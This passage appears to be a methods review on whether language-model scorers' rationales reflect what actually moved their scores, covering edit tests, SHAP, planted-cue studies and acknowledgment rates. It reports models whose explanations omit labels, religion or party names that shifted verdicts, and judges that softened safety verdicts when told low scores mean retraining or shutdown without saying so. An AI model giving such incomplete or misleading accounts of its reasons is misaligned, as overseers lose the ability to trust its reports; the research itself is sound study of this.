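Another version keeps the loaded words and removes the outlet's name, and a further one makes both changes. The scorer rates each version many times, always in a new conversation so that it can't compare them. Suppose the average scores are:

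| | Outlet named | Outlet removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words kept | 28 | 44 |
| Loaded words neutralised | 33 | 50 |

The effects are then:

- loaded words: 33 − 28 = 5
- outlet's name: 44 − 28 = 16
- interaction: (50 − 28) − 5 − 16 = 1

The interaction is the part of the total change that neither edit produces alone. It is small here, but it can be large when several features are each enough to produce the score, so the researcher should also make edits in combination.

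Finally, the researcher compares each feature's effect on the score with the emphasis the rationale gives it. The invented rationale discusses only the loaded words, which account for 5 points, and omits the outlet's name, which accounts for 16. The rationale is right that the words lowered the score, but an editor who acts on it will raise the score only to 33 and won't know why it is still so far from 50.

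Repeated scoring matters because many scorers give the same text different scores on different runs. Suppose the scores for one version have a standard deviation σ of 4 points. If the researcher averages *n* scores for each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is:

- standard error = σ × √(2/*n*)

With one score per version, the standard error is 5.7 points, which is larger than the 5-point effect of the loaded words. With 20 scores per version, it falls to 1.3 points, and the effect is clearly distinguishable from noise. The interaction depends on four averages, so its standard error is larger, at 1.8 points, and the observed 1-point interaction could easily be chance.

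It also helps to decide beforehand how large a change counts as an effect. *Would this change your answer?* tests claims that a particular edit changes a model's behaviour. One such claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether the model misstates the function's range. The paper counts a claim as true if the edit moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moves the rate by 15 or less. Claims with effects in between are counted as neither.

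A model may keep its verdict even after an edit that should change it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed responses in health conversations so that each should get the opposite verdict on the same criterion. The language-model judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other pairs, a rationale that cited the response's content would be suspect, unless the reversal had failed to change the part that mattered.

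### Influence and mentions on questions about social bias

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for questions that invite a stereotype, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer versions of these models may behave differently. The models answered questions rather than scoring texts, but the problem is similar, because a person's gender or wealth could influence the answer without appearing in the explanation.

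In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and nothing else changed, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

For the main experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote edited versions that removed or swapped one concept at a time. The tested models answered each version 50 times, with an explanation before the answer. The researchers then calculated three quantities:

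- causal effect: how much the distribution of answers changes when a concept changes, averaged over the edits
- implied effect: the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence
- faithfulness: the correlation between the causal and implied effects of the concepts in a question

They measured the change in answers with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. If *p* is the probability of an answer after the edit and *q* its probability before, the divergence is:

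- *D* = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

For the gender swap in the nursing example, this gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The implied effect of gender was 0. Each question has too few concepts to give reliable estimates on its own, so the researchers used a statistical model that shares information between questions.

On 30 questions adapted from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap heavily (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00). All three models averaged 0.95 on the five questions that the text clearly answered, such as who stayed in the car when one driver got out. It is reassuring that the method can give high scores when a model has good evidence to use and cite.

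On the ambiguous questions, explanations from the two GPT models nearly always cited what people were doing and left out who they were, regardless of what had influenced the answer. In one example, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". The table gives each concept's causal effect, then its implied effect.

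| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "Undetermined" and said that the men's actions were ambiguous. Yet when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were no clearer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity. A bias scorer might similarly give a neutral score to any text that mentions a religion, then cite the text's balanced wording as the reason.

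The table also shows a weakness of correlation as a measure. GPT-3.5 got 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never credited wealth, which had a large effect. On another question, GPT-4o got 0.80 although no concept had an effect above 0.03, because a correlation ignores the absolute size of the effects. With only two features, as in the invented sentence, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. A researcher studying a bias scorer should therefore report each feature's effect in points next to how often the rationales mention it.

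Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful. For GPT-3.5, the faithfulness score fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The model chose "undetermined" more often, so people's actions had less effect on its answers, but its explanations cited those actions as much as before.

### Praise for vocabulary in a literary scorer

Unlike Matton and colleagues, who tested answers to questions, Moëll (2026) tested scores for texts in *What is Good?*. DeepSeek R1 rated literary quality rather than bias, but it worked in the same way as a bias scorer, reading a text, reasoning about it and giving ratings out of 10.

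Moëll first collected 30 texts at six levels, from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf through news reports and blogs to anonymous forum posts. DeepSeek R1 put 24 of them at the right level. Its reasoning linked quality to careful craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and often cited "precise vocabulary" and "word choice" as strengths.

To test these reasons, Moëll took five famous passages, by Morrison, Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and made six worse versions of each. One version replaced sophisticated words with common ones, so that "spiteful" became "mean". Others flattened the rhythm, removed the imagery, made the voice generic or broke up complex sentences, and the last combined all of these edits. DeepSeek R1 scored every version in five separate runs. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, scored each version once.

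| Edit | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Flatter rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All combined | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores of DeepSeek R1's favourites by only 0.4 points, about a seventh of the drop from simplifying the structure. The reasoning seems to have overstated the importance of vocabulary, though its emphasis on craft fits the large effect of structure. Its account of voice was only partly right, since a generic voice lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points but Orwell's by just 0.4. A bias scorer might likewise depend on loaded words in opinion pieces and on something else in news reports, and an average over both would hide that difference.

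The effects of the vocabulary and structure edits are hard to compare, however, because the edits have no common unit. Changing "spiteful" to "mean" is a mild edit, while breaking up every long sentence is a drastic one. More drastic changes to the vocabulary might have lowered the scores much more. The study also has no count of how often vocabulary was praised in the reasoning, so there is no equivalent of the implied effect in *Walk the Talk?*. It does show that modest changes to a feature praised in the model's reasoning had little effect on its scores.

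The sample is also small, with the 25 measurements behind each DeepSeek R1 average coming from only five passages, so five other passages could give quite different results. The passages are also famous, and DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work in 6 of the 30 original traces, always for literary texts or prestige journalism. If it recognised *Beloved* despite the simpler words, Morrison's reputation may have kept its score high and made the effect of vocabulary look smaller. Reputation can't fully explain the scores, though, since the combined edit cut them by more than half.

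The repeated runs changed two of Moëll's findings. In the first run, simpler vocabulary did not lower the score, and the combined edit lowered it by slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. Over five runs, vocabulary had a small effect, and the combined loss of 5.6 was well below the sum of 8.1. Moëll attributes the gap to the bottom of the scale, since a passage that has already dropped to 4 can't lose another 5 points. Overlap between the edits probably also contributed, because flattening the rhythm and simplifying the structure both involve breaking up sentences. DeepSeek R1's scores for the same text typically varied by 0.33 points between runs, nearly as much as the effect of vocabulary.

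### SHAP and sentence deletion in teaching transcripts

Editing each feature by hand is slow, so researchers often use software to estimate the effects. One common method, SHAP, divides a model's output among the features of the input. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players.

The invented sentence shows how the rule works. Neutralising the loaded words raises the score by 5 if the outlet's name is still there and by 6 if it is gone (from 44 to 50). The Shapley value of the words is the average, 5.5. For the outlet's name, the two changes are 16 and 17, so its value is 16.5. The values add up to 22, the whole distance from 28 to 50, which means that the features share the interaction equally. For a set *N* of *n* features, the value of feature *i* is:

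- φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so for a long text SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these sets.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared SHAP with language models' own choices of important sentences. The score, from 1 to 7, rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in transcripts of 15-minute segments of elementary mathematics lessons. The team trained eight classifiers of older types, including BERT and RoBERTa, and used SHAP to rank sentences by their influence on each one's score. They also had nine open-weight language models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen3 families, score the segments and then list the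 ten most influential sentences.

They checked both kinds of ranking with a deletion test. They removed the top sentence and scored the segment again, then removed the next one, and so on up to ten. If the sentences influenced the score, removing them should move it more than removing random sentences of similar length. The table shows the total fall in the average score for the six models they tested against random deletion. A negative number means the score rose.

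| Scorer | Source of the ranking | Ten top sentences removed | Ten random sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT-base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | the model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | the model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' rationales, but these totals alone don't show that. The largest fall came from Qwen3-235B's own choices, and the average fall was almost the same for the eight classifiers (0.18) as for the nine language models (0.17). The spread of the scores is a better argument for SHAP. BERT-large's predictions stayed close to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.41 compared with 1.13 for Qwen3-235B, so a fall of 0.33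 is large for BERT-large.

The order of the changes also favours SHAP. If a ranking is correct, removing the top sentence should change the score more than removing the tenth. For BERT-large, removing the top sentence lowered the score by 0.08 and removing the tenth lowered it by only 0.01. For Qwen3-235B, removing the top sentence changed the score by 0.03 and removing the tenth changed it by 0.14. But these are averages in which rises and falls offset each other, so a sentence that lowered one teacher's score and a sentence that raised another's could cancel out, even if the model had identified both correctly.

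The two kinds of ranking agreed little. On average, SHAP's ten sentences and a language model's ten had one or two in common, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.062. But SHAP explained the classifiers, and different models may rely on different sentences, so the low agreement doesn't show that the language models misreported their reasons. The classifiers also scored poorly. The best had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as giving every segment the median score.

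The study's rationales were also unlike the reasons a bias scorer writes. They were lists of sentence numbers with no commentary, produced after the score. The prompt described the score as an expert's, although a model had predicted it. The language models were therefore explaining what they took to be someone else's judgement, so their choices are weak evidence about whether a model can report its own reasons. A fairer test would be to ask a scorer why it gave its score, then compare its answer with SHAP values for the same scorer.

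### When an edit changes more than its target

The edited version of the invented sentence replaces "gut" with "cut funding for". This removes a loaded word, but it also makes the sentence longer and the accusation milder. Some of the 5 points may come from the change in meaning rather than the change in tone.

Language models that write edits for researchers have the same problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it back. If only the sentiment had changed, a reward model's scores should have returned to where they started, but they didn't. The rewriting had also altered things like tone, length and typos.

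Their solution is to compare two rewritten texts, so that both contain these side effects:

- usual comparison: score(rewrite) − score(original)
- *RATE*: score(rewrite) − score(rewrite of the rewrite)

Suppose a model neutralises the loaded words in the invented sentence, and its score rises from 28 to 33. The researcher then asks the same model to put loaded language back, and the new version scores 30. The estimated effect of loaded language is the 3-point difference between the two rewrites, and the other 2 points come from the rewriting. Reber and colleagues prove that this method works on average if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction and add to the score independently of the target feature. A rewriter that always corrects typos would meet these conditions, but the change in the accusation's strength would not, because neutralising the words weakens the claim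 and restoring them strengthens it again.

People still have to read the edits. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each of their two datasets and found errors in 6% of the social-bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. In one error, GPT-4o was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but swapped their genders too. The researchers noticed and relabelled the result as the combined effect of race and gender, which they would otherwise have attributed to race alone.

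Removing a feature can also fail because the rest of the text implies it. One medical question describes a patient with anorexia who refuses food and insists that she is overweight. Deleting the diagnosis hardly changed the models' answers, probably because they could infer it. Similarly, a scorer might recognise an outlet from its house style after its name is removed, as DeepSeek R1 recognised famous novels without being told the author. Matton and colleagues think replacing a feature is safer than removing it, because the model may then use the new value instead of inferring the old one.

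Sometimes a researcher wants several things to change together. If the governor were a Democrat, a real article might describe the plan in different words, and changing only the party label would miss that. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds its edits from an explicit model of how each text came about, so that changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it. Its datasets include screening of job applicants' CVs, and it found that proprietary models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts than the other models tested. Changing one feature alone is usually better for checking a rationale, because a rationale is supposed to explain the score of the text as written.

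Deletion can also leave text that no one would write. Without "gut", the invented sentence reads "will rural hospitals", and the broken grammar may affect the score. *LIME-LLM* (2026) compares ordinary LIME, which deletes words, with a version that uses a language model to fill the gaps fluently. On a dataset of hateful posts, where deleting a slur often left nonsense, ordinary LIME scored 0.336 on the study's measure of explanation quality and the fluent version scored 0.627. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions also disrupted the lessons' dialogue, and that this may have affected the language models more than the classifiers.

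Mothilal and colleagues accept that edit tests like theirs measure only consistency between a model's outputs, and even perfect edits would not change that. This limitation matters less to an editor who wants to know what would change a score, because the test measures how the scorer responds to edits. But a researcher who wants to know how the scorer combines the words with the outlet's name would have to look inside the model.

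### Removing what the rationale does not mention

If a rationale omits something that influenced the score, a researcher can try to correct the rationale or remove the influence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) removes the influence. A second language model lists the concepts in the prompt and deletes those that the rationale does not name as influences. The original model then answers the shortened prompt in a new conversation.

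They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a hint that had changed the model's answer. The correlation between causal and implied effects rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since a hint that is no longer in the prompt can't influence the answer. The method depends on the second model finding every relevant concept, and on the new explanation attributing the answer to the same concepts as the old one.

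For the invented sentence, the method would delete the outlet's name because the rationale doesn't mention it, and the score would rise from 28 to 44. The loaded words would account for the remaining 6 points between 44 and 50, so the same rationale would cover everything the researcher had tested. Deletion is appropriate when a feature shouldn't affect the score, like the outlet's name when the task is to judge the wording. But the method would also delete a legitimate reason that the rationale left out, such as a slur later in the article, and that would be a mistake.

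## Do rationales leave out what moved the score?

When a rationale doesn't mention the outlet's name, a reader can't tell whether the name had no effect on the score or had an effect that the rationale omits. Researchers distinguish these cases with planted-cue tests. They attach a cue to a text, such as a date or an author label, change the cue while keeping the text the same, and measure how far the verdicts shift. They also measure the acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran such tests on models that answer questions, and later studies tested models used as scorers.

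### Verdicts that shift without a mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum, or the better of two short stories. The prompt labelled each text, for example describing one response as "written recently (in 2025)" and the other as written "a long time ago (in 1950)". The models judged 100 pairs this way, then judged them again with the labels swapped. Other labels gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or attributed the text to a person, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

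For the date labels, the shift is:

- shift = share of pairs in which the first text wins when labelled 2025 − share in which it wins when labelled 1950

If a model picks the first text 65 times out of 100 under the newer label and 35 times under the older one, the shift is 30 points. The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables give this net difference, which can be smaller. If 40 of the 100 verdicts flip towards the newer label and 10 towards the older one, half have flipped but the shift is still 30 points.

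The table gives the results for date labels, with shifts in points.

| Scorer | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: acknowledged | Stories: shift | Stories: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but its rationales never mentioned them in either task. Qwen3-235B's choices between stories shifted by 74 points towards authors labelled as educated, but only 13% of its rationales mentioned education. Gender labels shifted no model by more than 6 points, and no rationale mentioned them.

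GPT-4o's result is the clearest. None of its 200 rationales on factual answers mentions the date, including every case in which the date changed the verdict. The 57% for Qwen3-235B is harder to interpret because it also covers cases in which the date changed nothing. In total, 114 of its rationales mention the date and 86 don't. A shift of 32 points requires at least 32 flipped pairs, or 64 rationales, and all 64 could in principle be among the 86 that don't mention the date.

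The paper describes these rationales as chains of thought, but the prompt asked for the selected response first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". The rationales are therefore after-the-fact justifications, and the study can't show whether reasons written before the verdict would have mentioned the labels. The prompt also instructed the models to judge factual answers on correctness and clarity, so they will naturally explain their choices in those terms. This narrows the finding, but it still applies to many bias scorers. For example, Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge television transcripts first and explain its judgments afterward.

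Reasons written before the verdict might mention more of what moved the score. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, alongside Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The models labelled 1,520 chatbot responses safe or unsafe under four system prompts, making 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added a consequence: low-scoring models would have to be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

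On two safety benchmarks, these sentences lowered the average rate of unsafe verdicts by 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the scorer and the consequence. The largest drop was for DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful responses, from 33.1% to 23.3% under the promise of wide deployment. On a third benchmark, made up of general questions, however, the threat of shutdown made DeepSeek-V3 label refusals unsafe more often, by 11.3 points.

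Gupta and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 did not acknowledge the stated consequence in any of 4,560 passages of reasoning. This figure is doubtful. It comes from a keyword search whose list includes ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". Such a list should have produced at least a few false matches in thousands of passages about dangerous requests, so a count of zero may point to a fault in the search. The detailed results also list only 3,460 DeepSeek-R1 judgments under these prompts. The softer verdicts don't depend on the search and look sound. If someone read a sample of the reasoning and confirmed the zero, it would be strong evidence against relying on chains of thought.

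### Mentions without a shift

A scorer can also mention a cue that has little or no effect on its verdicts. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in mathematics between how often added text changes a model's answer and how often the model acknowledges that text. The study added irrelevant sentences, a stray number or a friend's wrong answer to 500 school problems. GPT-4o went from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.3% of 1,500 trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.2%, but GPT-4o's acknowledgment rate was 13% and Claude's was 75%. Two scorers could likewise be equally affected by outlet names while only one regularly mentions them.

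Most of these acknowledgments came from trials in which the planted material did no harm. A response counted only if it flagged the material with a word such as "irrelevant" or "incorrect", not if it quoted the friend's answer without rejecting it. Claude's 75% therefore mostly measures how often it points out a distraction. Claude acknowledged the planted material in 10 of its 18 failures and GPT-4o in 4 of 19, but these are too few failures to show whether Claude also reports distractions that mislead it. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Claude, so other answers must have changed from wrong to right, and some of the failures may have been due to chance.

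### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints. In their tests on small models, when a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They argue that this omission alone does not make the reasoning unfaithful, and they support this with two further experiments.

In one, they asked whether a model that omits a hint in one chain of thought would mention it in another. They sampled 128 chains of thought for each question and kept the *n* that ended in the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen samples mentions it is:

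- faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since the models can mention the hint but don't always do so.

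The 0.9 is possible even if most of the chains of thought don't mention the professor. When *n* is large, the formula is close to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single sample mentions the professor. At *k* = 16, a *p* of only 13% gives 0.89. An editor who receives one rationale would then have an 87% chance of getting one that doesn't mention the professor.

The rise with *k* is also weak evidence for incompleteness. A fixed chance of a mention in each sample would produce a steady rise, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a rise doesn't fit mentions that occur at random. Judged against their own annotations, most of the mentions their detector flagged were false (36% precision), and it missed most of the real ones (31% recall). False alarms add up across samples because a single flagged mention in 16 samples is enough to count.

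For all three small models, faithful@*k* barely rose when the hint was in a metadata field or took the form of black squares beside the suggested answer. Drawing more samples doesn't help much if a model almost never mentions that kind of cue. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, faithful@*k* rose somewhat for all three kinds of hint. An outlet's name often reaches a scorer as metadata, so a researcher who plans to collect many rationales and search them for the name should first check whether the scorer ever mentions it.

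The other experiment asked whether a chain of thought that omits the hint still carries the hint's influence. Let *x* be the prompt without the hint and *r* the reasoning the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *r*ₕ be the prompt and reasoning with the hint. If *p* is now the probability of the hinted answer, mediation analysis compares two averages over the questions:

- direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *r*) − *p*(*x*, *r*)
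- indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *r*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *r*)

The direct effect is what changes when the hint is added to the prompt and the reasoning stays fixed. The indirect effect is what changes when the prompt has no hint but the reasoning is replaced with reasoning written when the hint was present.

The same calculation works for a scorer that writes its rationale before giving a score. Suppose the invented sentence scores 44 without the outlet's name. Adding the name but keeping the old rationale gives 34, a direct effect of −10. Leaving the name out but inserting the rationale written when it was present gives 40, an indirect effect of −4. Making both changes gives 28, a total effect of −16, so the remaining −2 is an interaction.

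When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata hints, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under metadata hints made the hinted answer less likely.

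So a chain of thought can influence an answer without naming the hint that shaped it, but that doesn't show that it explains the answer. An outlet's name might lead a scorer to look harder for loaded words, and the words it lists might then lower the score. The rationale would be a real cause of the score, but a reader would not learn that the scorer would have listed milder words for the same sentence under another name. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this omission doesn't make the remarks about the words false, but if the name accounts for 16 points, the rationale is incomplete even by the standard of Barez and colleagues. An editor who relied on it would be misled whether researchers called it incomplete or unfaithful.

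### What counts as a mention

A rationale can mention an outlet without presenting it as a reason for the score. For example, it might begin "This editorial from the *Guardian* calls the plan reckless" and then discuss only the word "reckless". A study's result can depend on whether it counts such mentions as acknowledgments.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the 10,276 influenced answers from *Lie to Me*. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments of the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the answers without a match produced the earlier figure of 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, produced a figure of 69.7%. The detectors disagreed mostly on certain kinds of hint.

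| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading information | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For opinions, the search and panel accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the search and panel rejected. In these cases, most models apparently named the person whose opinion they had read but didn't say they relied on it. The choice of detector also changed how the models ranked. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search and panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the search and panel and third with Claude.

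Qwen3-235B's 57%, like DeepSeek-R1's 39%, therefore depends on the counting rule. Young's results cast less doubt on the zero reported for GPT-4o in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. That study counted explicit references to the label, and a stricter rule that also required stated reliance on it could not raise the count. A researcher studying outlet names should report mentions and stated reliance separately and have people read a sample of the rationales.

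### Swapping parties, religions and speakers

The test closest to bias scoring did not include rationales. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. Each statement was shown with no party named and with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Compared with no party, the Green label raised the chance of a positive rating by 13.9 points, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party raised the chance of a negative rating by 17.2 points. In an earlier experiment, only these two parties' labels affected human coders' ratings, but the centre-left and centre-right labels also affected the language models' ratings.

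Some of this shift may be reasonable, since "modern and objective" could mean different policies when different parties say it. But a rationale that quoted only those words would not explain why the same statement got different labels. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models' agreement with political statements varied with whether the supposed speaker came from China, the United States or France. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) also cites an experiment in which the tone assigned to identical phrases changed with their political target.

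Outlet names could work the same way, because models have learned something about outlets' slant. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) had GPT-4 rate the slant of news sites from their web addresses alone. GPT-4 declined to rate little-known sites more often than well-known ones, and its ratings of them were less accurate. Swapping one famous name for another might therefore move a bias score more than swapping one obscure name for another, so a test should include both.

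The nearest evidence that combines paired edits with the models' reasons comes from decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in job, loan and university applications and gave both versions to seven models. They looked only at pairs in which the decision flipped, which avoids counting mentions where the attribute changed nothing. They counted an attribute as mentioned only if the reasoning treated it as a factor in the decision, even if only to dismiss it.

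Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped with the applicant's religion. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A reader who saw either explanation alone would have had little reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

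The 12.4% may understate how often Claude cited religion when it mattered. The reported effect and its significance level imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were due to chance, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips caused by religion. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in about 44 of the flipped cases. Depending on how many of those 44 were among the 90, it acknowledged religion in anywhere from none to nearly half of the cases where religion mattered. Scoring each version several times would narrow that range.

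Models also differed greatly in how often they mentioned such attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. Grok sometimes mentioned a person's background only to call it irrelevant, so a mention doesn't prove that the background affected the response. Rationales from bias scorers can also reveal outside associations. GPT-4o's did so for social justice movements, and Wang and colleagues found rationales in which the model linked climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans.

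### Newer models

Recent models may be less sensitive to some labels. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments. Labels credited the comments to a person, an AI system or a mix of the two. People rated fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. If a label has no effect on the score, a rationale that omits it leaves out nothing that mattered. But the researchers chose politically neutral topics and did not test party or outlet names.

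Models released in 2026 still leave out influences that change their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's preferences, for instance that they were liberal or conservative, either in a plain summary or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information appeared in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

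Gema and colleagues looked for reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than a mention. They combined the two measures of a planted-cue test into one:

- unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's politics and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's politics without the reasoning recording it. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The second comparison is relevant to outlet names because a name doesn't state a slant, so the scorer has to infer it. However, the models were answering users,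 and some adjustment to a user's views may be acceptable in that role but not in a scorer's.

Asking for fuller reporting did not reliably narrow the gap between tools and user messages. An instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed it in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence rose in user messages, rather than because it fell in tool results. When GPT-5.6-Luna replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the detector, it found higher rates of recording in every model but the same main differences between conditions. So a comparison within one study can hold even when the rates depend on the detector, as Young found.

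### How much a missing mention tells a researcher

None of these studies both swapped outlet or party names in a bias scorer's input and checked its rationales. But evidence from related tasks is enough to show that researchers can't conclude a name had no effect just because the rationale doesn't mention it. The strength of the evidence from an omission depends on the scorer, and researchers can use Bayes' rule to work it out.

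Let *q* be the share of scores that the outlet's name affects, *a* the acknowledgment rate for those scores, and *b* the rate at which rationales mention the name when it had no effect. If a rationale does not mention the name, the probability that the name affected the score is:

- *q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose the name affects half of the scores, and the scorer never mentions it when it has no effect. If *a* is 0, as for GPT-4o and the date labels, a rationale that omits the name leaves the probability that the name affected the score at 50%. If *a* is 75%, the omission lowers that probability to 20%. A mention can also be weak evidence. If *a* is instead 60% and *b* is 45%, a mention raises the probability only from 50% to 57%.

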